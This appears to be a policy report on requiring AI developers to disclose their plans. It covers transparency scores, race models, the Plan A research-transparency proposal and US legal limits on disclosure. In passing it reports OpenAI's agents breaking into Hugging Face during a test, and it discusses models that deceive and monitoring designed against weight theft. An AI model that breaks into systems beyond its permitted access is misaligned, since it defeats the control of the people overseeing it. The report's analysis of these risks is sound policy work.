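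Disclosure can also do harm. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jar up close, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and they suggested about $16 on average. Others earned more when the estimate was high. They suggested about $20 if the volunteers did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did.

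The volunteers discounted the advice after this warning, but not by enough, and they ended up worse off than those who had heard no warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and the warning may have made them feel entitled to mislead.

The game was played for small sums, and company boards may behave differently, but it still gives reason for caution about evaluators. Anyone can find out that Accenture is Anthropic's business partner as well as its evaluator, but that doesn't tell a reader how much to discount Accenture's findings. A developer that publishes a frightening risk estimate might also feel that it has done its duty and can carry on.

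In later experiments, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that disclosure helped when advisers could avoid conflicts of interest. Many turned down the incentive to mislead so they would have nothing to disclose. A duty to disclose is therefore most promising for practices a company could easily stop, such as hiring a business partner as its evaluator, and less promising for the commercial pressure to release models, which no company can escape by itself.

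### Five AI companies on one scorecard

The best record of how much AI companies disclose over time is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that many products can be built on.) The index scores each company on 100 questions about how it builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company gets a point for each adequate disclosure, even if the information reflects badly on it, so a company that behaves recklessly could still score 100 by disclosing everything.

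*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The five best-known American frontier developers all scored below 50.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
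| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The average fell partly because the test and the group of companies changed. The researchers made the test harder in 2025, when 55 of the questions were new and only 9 were unchanged. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

But some of the fall is real. In 2024, the Israeli company AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to prepare a report on themselves, compared with 30 percent in 2025. Anthropic prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers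 had to compile that year's report.

In economic theory, voluntary disclosure should work better than this. If a company can prove the quality of its product at no cost, the best company will do so, then the second best, until only the worst has a reason to stay silent and everyone can infer its quality from that. Restaurants in Los Angeles seem to fit the theory. Jin and Leslie found that hygiene grade cards had nearly the same effect where displaying them was optional as where it was compulsory, though owners may have expected it to become compulsory everywhere.

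The theory doesn't fit AI companies well. Disclosure can reveal their trade secrets or expose them to lawsuits, and customers don't seem to treat silence as a bad sign. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM with a score of 95, scored much higher, perhaps because business customers ask more questions.

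The fall in scores is a reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure, which companies can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient. But the index measures only what companies say, so the fall isn't evidence that a legal duty would improve their conduct. The index is also a poor guide to their plans. Nine of the 13 companies got the point for publishing a roadmap, but a list of upcoming products or features was enough. Only four had tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release.

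### Would it work for AI plans?

Disclosure seems to have had the most effect where everyone had to answer the same questions, readers could compare the answers, and some readers could withhold something the discloser wanted. Disclosure of AI plans currently falls well short of all three conditions, though the first would be easy to meet.

Researchers who register a trial all enter its main outcome in the same place on the same form, but AI developers publish their goals and safety frameworks in whatever form they like. A short standard form could cover the parts of a checkable plan, and a register of these plans should keep every old version.

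AI companies' figures are harder to compare than figures for benzene, which can be measured in pounds everywhere, because AI companies invent their own measures. A reader can't tell which company has automated more by comparing OpenAI's success rate on delegated tasks with Anthropic's share of lightly supervised research. Regulators could prescribe a few common measures, but companies would then have a reason to improve their results on those measures at the expense of everything else. Ho and colleagues cite a study of report cards for heart surgery, which concluded that the cards had made society worse off because they affected which patients hospitals chose to treat. An AI company might similarly set itself easy goals.

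The hardest requirement to meet is an audience that can act on what is disclosed. Medical journals made registration matter by refusing to publish unregistered trials, and a diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window can eat elsewhere. Someone who dislikes Larkfield's plan can complain or switch to a competitor, but the competitor may have the same plan. Government departments have more power because they could refuse to buy from a developer that hasn't registered a plan or has quietly dropped one. Employees have some power too, since a company can't easily replace its best researchers, but they could lose it if the company succeeds in automating their work. California's regulators would have the most power if the legislature adopted the November recommendations.

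A compulsory register would therefore probably make it harder for companies to redefine success after the fact, as long as somebody checked. There is much less reason to expect it to slow them down, unless someone who read the plans had the power to stop them.

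## Could disclosure help rivals or speed up a race?

Larkfield's competitors would also read its plan. A competitor could copy a method from it, or learn how close the race is and cut corners to win. A plan can leave out the technical detail needed for copying, but a date and a test score might be enough to make a competitor cut corners.

### A race between two developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. It describes each team with three numbers:

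- Capability, c, is how good the team is at building AI. It lies between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Safety, s, is how much care the team chooses to take, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Enmity, e, is how much the team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

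Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compare three situations. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows everyone's capability. A law that made companies publish their progress would tend to bring about the third.

The result for that last case takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. To win, the second team has to be less careful than the leader by more than Δ, so its AI would work with a probability just under s − Δ. If it gives way instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, which the second team values at 1 − e. It therefore gives way when

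> s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without provoking a challenge, so it chooses s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than 0.2 without giving the second team a reason to overtake. At that level, the second team would get 0.1 by overtaking (0.2 − 0.1) and 0.1 by giving way (0.5 × 0.2), and the race ends in disaster 80 percent of the time. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety. These values match Armstrong and colleagues' formula, but they are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic.

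A narrow lead that everyone can see is therefore dangerous even when the leader is very capable. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, and the winner is reckless only when all of them are weak. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
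|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A higher µ means that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information can increase the danger, and universal ignorance is the safest situation in every row of the table. But no law could restore that ignorance. In 2013 they could reasonably say that AI researchers were close to ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies that set dates for building an automated researcher think they know much more than that. A disclosure law would move them from the fourth column to the fifth, which raises the danger in two rows, lowers it in one, and leaves it unchanged in the other.

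### Capabilities and promises

The teams in this model learn about each other's capabilities but can't make promises about safety. An AI plan could contain both information about capabilities and promises about safety, which have very different effects.

If the two teams with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5 simply race, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.2 and the second team 0.1. If they instead both promise complete safety, and each can verify that the other is keeping its word, the leader still wins, its AI is certain to work, and both payoffs rise fivefold, to 1 and 0.5.

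A promise from the leader alone would backfire. If the leader committed to complete safety, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.9, and would prefer that outcome to the 0.5 it gets from giving way. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its pledge to pause even if its competitors did not. If both teams made the promise, each would still be tempted to cut safety to get ahead, so they need a way to detect and penalize cheating.

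Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of a dangerous race, and note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust those agreements need. Their result is therefore a reason to be cautious about publishing who is ahead, but only a weak reason to keep safety conditions secret, especially if every developer has to publish them at the same time.

### When a small lead decides the race

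In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and apply the model to two states. They call a race decisive when a small advantage nearly guarantees victory, and they measure this with a number, m:

> chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

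Here k is a state's score, which is its capability minus its safety. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50.

Publishing capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, the net effect depends on m, which is lower when luck matters more to the outcome. When m is below about 6, publishing capabilities makes the race safer, because neither state gains much from cutting corners when luck could easily decide the outcome. Above that, it makes the race more dangerous.

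They illustrate the model with four episodes from the Cold War and after.

| | Rivals thought to be close | Rivals thought to be far apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, and its rivals did not join a race | The United States wrongly believed that it was far behind in long-range missiles and built them rapidly |
| **Capabilities public** | The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the United States launched a satellite within four months | Most states gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for civilian technology |

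Of these examples, the missile race best supports the case for disclosure. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviets to have hundreds of them as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had 4. The United States had built 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented the race. Because Khrushchev's public claim was false, the episode is a better argument for checking disclosures than for merely requiring them.

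South Africa's programme fits those supporters' view less well, because secrecy probably did help to prevent a race. Secrecy also kept other countries from objecting as strongly as they might have. These four episodes were chosen to illustrate a theory, and they are too few to confirm it.

People disagree about how decisive the AI race is. If AI systems that do research can turn a lead of a few weeks into an overwhelming one, the race is very decisive, and publishing the gap between companies would be most dangerous just when the public most wants to know it. But if competitors can copy every advance in AI within months, luck and persistence matter more, and openness is safer. The race to build the atomic bomb became more decisive as research progressed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing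 major results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and their work was secret.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. This seems to describe AI better than a race in which only the winner can cause harm, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won the race.

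### Which kinds of openness help

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separates several kinds of openness that people often discuss as one. Bostrom wrote it when leading companies still published much of their research, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

| What a developer opens | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Outsiders can study advanced systems, and a small group is less likely to monopolise them | Competitors catch up, so the leader can't afford to slow down | Depends on timing, with lower costs early on |
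| Safety methods and risk analysis | Everyone can use and improve them | They may reveal how to build more capable systems | Good, if little else leaks |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | The race may intensify | Mixed |
| Goals, values and governance | Trust grows, and projects with widely shared goals gain support | Few | Generally welcome |

Bostrom's main worry is that sharing code would remove the option of pausing. Suppose a developer has built a powerful AI but needs another six months to make it controllable. If its nearest competitor is a year behind, the developer can do the work and stay ahead. If everyone has its code, a less careful competitor may run the AI during those six months. The developer would also find it harder to accept a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

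Bostrom is less concerned that openness would speed up AI research in general. Shared discoveries save other researchers from duplicating work, but a rule that stops companies from profiting from their ideas may reduce investment. He can't say which effect of such a rule would be larger, and he expects changes in speed to matter less than how close the competitors are.

His distinctions support the case for disclosing plans. He points out that the benefits of better preparation come from knowing a project's plans and capabilities, and don't require access to its code. A company can state its goal, its safety conditions and who makes its decisions without helping anyone build a better model.

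### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, wants to go much further. Its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, described a race to superintelligence that ended in disaster. On 9 July 2026 the project published a proposal for avoiding such an outcome. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040.

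AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and five others, recommends that the United States and China agree to slow AI development and make the research public. It is written as a story in which the two countries reach this agreement in 2029. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered four ways of handling information under such a deal. They don't claim to be security experts, but they made rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress (better methods of building AI, as opposed to more chips) would leak out.

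| Regime | What can leave the research data centres | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except model weights, much of the training data and some other sensitive information | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports that both countries approve, models ready for customers, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
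| Algorithmic security | Models ready for customers; researchers and auditors have to stay inside and can't communicate with the outside world | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale AI research stops | No new progress to leak |

They prefer the first regime. The figure is 67 percent rather than higher because some progress consists of huge datasets, which are harder to pass on than a new model design. Filtered transparency would give up most public scrutiny but reduce the leak by only 20 percentage points, mainly because researchers would go home remembering what they had seen. Algorithmic security would keep far more secret, but only by confining researchers to a data centre.

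#### How it would work

Companies would still own their data centres, but those used for research would be separate from those that serve customers. American and Chinese monitors would make sure that every research centre logged its activity in databases with different levels of access:

- An opaque internal database would hold model weights, some training data and other sensitive material. Nobody could look at its contents directly, including the company's own researchers.
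- A transparent internal database would hold everything else, such as code, instructions to the AI systems and the systems' written reasoning. People working inside the centre could read it.
- A public database would record everything that went in or out. Anyone could request material from the transparent internal database, and whatever came out would be available to everybody.

Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, with people bidding for the capacity in a continuous auction, would help prevent theft of a model's weights. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take almost 12 days to copy out, though the code for a new training method might take only seconds. A thief could wait 12 days, so the limit would protect the weights only if monitors also noticed the transfer.

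Members of the public could buy computing time inside the centres and experiment on unfinished models. Customers' ordinary conversations with AI would not become public.

#### What it is meant to achieve

Kokotajlo and his co-authors mainly want governments and companies to make better decisions. Officials judging whether a new technique is safe would no longer depend on the companies' own experts, who have a conflict of interest. Anyone could examine the evidence, and many more researchers could work on making the latest models safe.

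The next most important reason for disclosure is that it would make abuses of power harder. If every step of training were on record, a company could not secretly train a model to favour its owners, and a government could not secretly order it to. Courts and legislatures could also see whether a regulator was treating companies fairly.

Openness might even weaken the race. Suppose a company is considering an AI design whose reasoning people can't read. Today it may feel it has to investigate the design in case a competitor does so first. If all research were public, the company would see any competitor's attempt immediately, and could expect little lasting advantage from its own.

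Bostrom expects shared code to make competition more dangerous, but under Plan A a treaty would limit how fast anyone may advance, so a company that paused would not automatically fall behind. If a government forced companies to publish their algorithms without limiting how fast they advance, Bostrom's warning would apply in full.

In the race model, safety equals the lead divided by enmity, so if openness halves the lead, enmity must also halve to keep safety the same. Sharing the technology might well reduce enmity, since the loser would get more of the benefits, but nobody knows by how much.

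### The objections to Plan A

Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect leading AI companies and much of the US government to dislike their proposal. Companies would lose trade secrets that are legally protected and worth enormous sums. Plan A's supporters partly intend this loss, because a company that can't keep a discovery to itself has less reason to race for it. Bostrom's uncertainty about investment applies here too. People who want a slowdown may welcome a drop in companies' research spending, but some critics expect free publication to speed up research. When Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, for example, they gave competitors the basis for today's leading language models.

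#### Secret projects

Published algorithms would also help anyone building AI in secret. If the leak estimates are right, a covert project would get about 43 percent more algorithmic progress under total transparency than under filtered transparency (67 ÷ 47). Kokotajlo and his co-authors reply that protecting algorithms from a determined state is extremely difficult anyway. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) likewise describes frontier AI research as vulnerable to espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party.

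They would rather discourage companies from discovering dangerous algorithms. They would also steer research towards improvements that need more computing power than a covert project would have. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo argues that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up.

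This answer is convincing as long as powerful AI needs a large data centre. If researchers found a method that worked on modest hardware, publishing it would let anyone use it, and no treaty could reverse that. Some critics would therefore restrict communication between researchers. Kokotajlo is open to this if governments ever have the will, but worries that it would make public assessment of the risks worse. If two governments both kept such a method secret, each could also use it without the other knowing.

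#### The American lead over China

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months. Total transparency would let China close much of that gap. Kokotajlo wants other countries to catch up because he fears that a few people who controlled the best AI could dominate everyone else. He also argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too.

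Game theory gives some support to sharing with a rival in some circumstances. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* as showing that a large gap between rivals is safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high, presumably because a hostile state that is far behind has more reason to take risks. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the other state gives up a dangerous technology in return. States offered a similar exchange under the nuclear treaty. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

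China may not want a deal. The critique points out that China leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI would ruin it. A Plan A co-author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to negotiate. That is true, but it doesn't explain how both countries would want a deal at the same time. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), discusses a similar objection, that China would accept equality but not a permanent American lead. He thinks an agreement would be difficult but notes that many deals look impossible until shortly before governments sign them.

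A more basic problem is how countries would settle disputes once the research is public. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators approve, American regulators are alarmed, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critique's objection is that this is no procedure for settling disputes, and that the two countries would be reluctant to sign without one, since under Plan A each could destroy the other's computing power if it accepted the loss of its own. The plan's author answered that he and his colleagues had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better arrangement, and thought even the loose one was better than the present situation. The problem is easier for a disclosure law in one country, because a legislature can specify who makes the final decision.

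#### Safety work for show

Total transparency might also lead companies to choose safety tests they expect to pass, because they couldn't hide a bad result, such as evidence that a model deceives people. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call this "safety theater" and accept it as a drawback. Filtered transparency would reduce the problem by showing the results to fewer people. But total transparency would let outsiders buy computing time and run the missing tests themselves, which no company has to allow today.

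#### How people reacted

Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagreed with parts of Plan A but praised its push for transparency. The writer Ramez Naam supports outside audits and more transparency, but he called the plan's controls on computing a recipe for authoritarianism. The July critique warned that equipment for monitoring data centres could also let governments watch almost everything people do with AI. A Plan A author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of use were private.

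Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought the two sides disagreed mainly about how powerful AI will become. Giving up trade secrets and a national lead would be a terrible decision if superintelligence is decades away, but keeping them may be a worse one if it is likely by 2030. Buterin didn't know which was the case.

Kokotajlo's team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. METR's Ajeya Cotra would like research to be open, but she also expects no more than a system of outside audits. She argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that total transparency would allow rules to be less precise, because specialists at rival companies would see when someone was violating the spirit of a rule. But it would require forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up their secrets, and the United States to give up much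 of its lead. Her forecast seems right, not least because companies have already begun to admit auditors, while none has offered to publish all its research.

### Delay, totals and tiers

A government that wanted some of these benefits without helping competitors could make companies wait before publishing, combine their figures, or show different information to different people.

Delaying disclosure works best for technical details. A competitor eight months behind would probably learn little from a method the leader published after a year, although companies further back might still benefit. Delay is much less suitable for plans, because people can't influence a training run that has already finished.

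By publishing only combined figures, a regulator can show the public how fast the industry is moving without revealing how close the race is. Suppose Larkfield and four other developers each report the percentage of their research that AI does without supervision, and the regulator publishes only the average, which is 60. Larkfield, whose own figure is 80, can work out that the others average 55. But it can't tell whether its nearest competitor is at 55 or 79, and in the race model, the gap between the leader and its nearest competitor determines how reckless the leader becomes. With only two companies, though, each could calculate the other's figure exactly.

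Tiered access is more flexible. Bostrom notes that developers might aim disclosures at the audiences most likely to use them constructively. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that, for models people can download and modify, a risk assessment should determine how openly a developer releases each one. A government could use the same method to decide how openly to release each part of an AI plan. The division below is a judgement based on the arguments above.

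| Part of the plan | What a competitor could do with it | Who could see it first |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Little, if the company states it broadly | The public |
| Date | Try to get there sooner | The regulator, with a range of dates for the public |
| Measure of success | Work out how close the race is, if it includes current scores | The public for the test, the regulator for the scores |
| Safety condition | Copy it, which would be welcome | The public |
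| Stopping condition | Prepare to overtake during a halt | The public, if every developer has to publish one |
| Who decides | Very little | The public |

Most of the plan could therefore be public from the start. The exact dates and scores are harder, because outsiders need them to check whether a company is keeping to its plan. The regulator could release them once the date had passed, or earlier if the company missed a safety condition. Until then, it would hold every major developer's schedule. Together these would be a more attractive target for spies than any single company's schedule, so it would be better for the regulator not to collect algorithms or code too.

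## What legal limits does compulsory disclosure meet?

If American legislators made Larkfield and its competitors publish their AI plans, the companies could object on three legal grounds. The First Amendment limits when a government can make a company speak. The Fifth Amendment may require the government to pay for trade secrets it exposes. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to share their plans with each other. A disclosure law can survive all three objections, but they affect what it can require.

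### Free speech

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, and companies have both. American courts apply one of three tests to a law that compels speech:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what somebody has to say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely pass, according to the legal website Lawfare.
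- **The Central Hudson test**, from a 1980 case, applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- **The Zauderer test**, from 1985, applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about what a company sells. The government needs little more than a sensible reason. In the original case, Ohio could make a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" add that losing clients might still owe court costs.

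Governments can more easily compel a company to disclose facts than to state opinions. Customers benefit from accurate information and a seller has little legitimate interest in withholding it, whereas a company made to state an opinion has to take a side.

California required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderated content, including whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A trial judge applied the Zauderer test and let the law stand because companies only had to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but its opinions about them were not. Whether a post about election fraud is misinformation is a political question, and California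 could not make a company answer it unless the law passed strict scrutiny.

California had argued that the law was only a transparency measure. Smith replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" If every disclosure about a business counted as commercial speech, a state could make a company reveal its managers' political affiliations. The court suggested that California might have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories without making them define those categories, but it didn't promise that such a law would survive.

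The state has so far had more success defending a law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to extracts on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he thought consumers were entitled to consider this information when choosing a model, treated the summaries as commercial speech, and found the Central Hudson test more suitable than Zauderer. The state won narrowly, as Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood (MLex, 2026). xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that make companies give accurate information about their products.

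#### Intentions and forecasts

A court can treat a statement of intent as a statement of fact. In an English case of 1885, company directors had raised money by misdescribing how they would spend it. They said that they had only stated an intention, but the court held them liable, and one judge remarked that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. Whether Larkfield's board has decided to start a training run in March is likewise a fact. The First Amendment question differs from fraud, but a court could plausibly treat a law requiring disclosure of that decision much as Bernal treated the one on training data.

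Forecasts of danger are harder to compel. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring a cancer warning on the weedkiller glyphosate, because most agencies that had studied the chemical disagreed with the warning. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so a law requiring every developer to publish its estimate of the probability might well face strict scrutiny.

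The closest test so far is a challenge by business groups to two California climate laws. One requires big companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires them to report the financial risks they face from a warming climate. A trial judge in the Central District of California refused to block either law (*Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended the risk-reporting law during the appeal but let the emissions law go ahead. It did not explain why it treated them differently, but the suspended law is the one that requires companies to assess future risks.

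SB 53 may be vulnerable too. It makes developers explain how they handle "catastrophic risk", a category the state defined, and a developer could compare this to being asked about "hate speech". California could reply that a safety framework describes how a company controls its own product, while a moderation policy is about other people's opinions. California's argument seems stronger, particularly for the parts of a framework that describe tests and procedures.

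### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property in this sense. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health and safety studies that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell its pesticides. The company objected when Congress allowed the agency to publish such studies and use them to assess competitors' products.

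Whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on what the law had said when it handed over each study:

| When Monsanto submitted the study | What the law said about secrecy | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would keep trade secrets confidential | Yes, if it reduced the secret's value |
| From October 1978 | The EPA could publish health and safety data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms and wanted the licence |

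Even for the studies in the middle row, Monsanto could only seek compensation, not stop publication. Legislators who want AI plans to become public should say so before companies file any, because a state that promised confidentiality in 2027 and published the plans in 2029 might have to compensate the companies.

It is less clear that a government can require companies to disclose secrets as a condition of doing ordinary business. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In 2015 the Supreme Court said that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for farmers' property, and distinguished Monsanto's case as one about hazardous substances. A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a hazardous product, such as a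 pesticide, or an ordinary one, such as raisins. The Hugging Face break-in makes the comparison with pesticides easier, though a model that has never left the laboratory isn't yet for sale.

xAI made a takings claim against the training-data law as well. In Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the case is worth following because later challenges to AI laws could reuse its arguments. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), Bernal accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI hadn't shown that its own data was. He complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported.

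SB 53 mostly avoids the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The weakness is that the company makes the first decision about what is secret. A plan can qualify as a trade secret, because American law protects business information that is valuable to competitors and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. A fact that is merely embarrassing does not qualify, but readers can't easily tell which kind was redacted.

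### Competition law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows AI development on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little risk under the Act. But if competitors agree to slow down together, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit output, which is normally illegal whatever the reason for it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

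A safety motive may not be a legal defence for restricting competition. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Competitors who collude seldom write it down, so courts look for other signs of an agreement, which can include public announcements. In the early 1990s the US Justice Department accused airlines of bargaining through a shared fare database. An airline would announce a fare increase for a future date, see whether others matched it, and withdraw it if they didn't. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts, told investors on a conference call what prices the company would charge if its only rival didn't pursue Valassis's customers.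 The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival never accepted. Both cases ended in settlements.

An AI plan could contain a similar invitation, such as "we will hold back our next model until autumn if the others do". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told regulators that exchanges of forward-looking innovation plans should remain "highly suspect" (a16z, 2026).

#### The September lawsuit

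On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. They want to represent subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the leaders of the other three companies publicly accepted Amodei's proposal the day he made it, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July letter in which employees asked for help to slow automated AI development. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their claim that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They don't object to a company slowing down alone.

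Unlike most such plaintiffs, the subscribers can point to a public exchange of views between rivals, but it is doubtful that this amounts to an agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough without facts that suggest they agreed to it. A leader who says that the industry should slow down hasn't promised to delay any particular model. Also, much of what the leaders wanted was government action, and antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for rules. The case would be stronger if the companies had exchanged dates.

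#### A waiver or guidance?

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, because the two together could keep out new competitors. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

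He is probably right about some conversations. In a 2014 statement, the federal competition agencies said that companies can usually share technical information about cyberattacks. But as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes, the statement does not cover strategic plans and may not help companies that want to coordinate the timing of releases.

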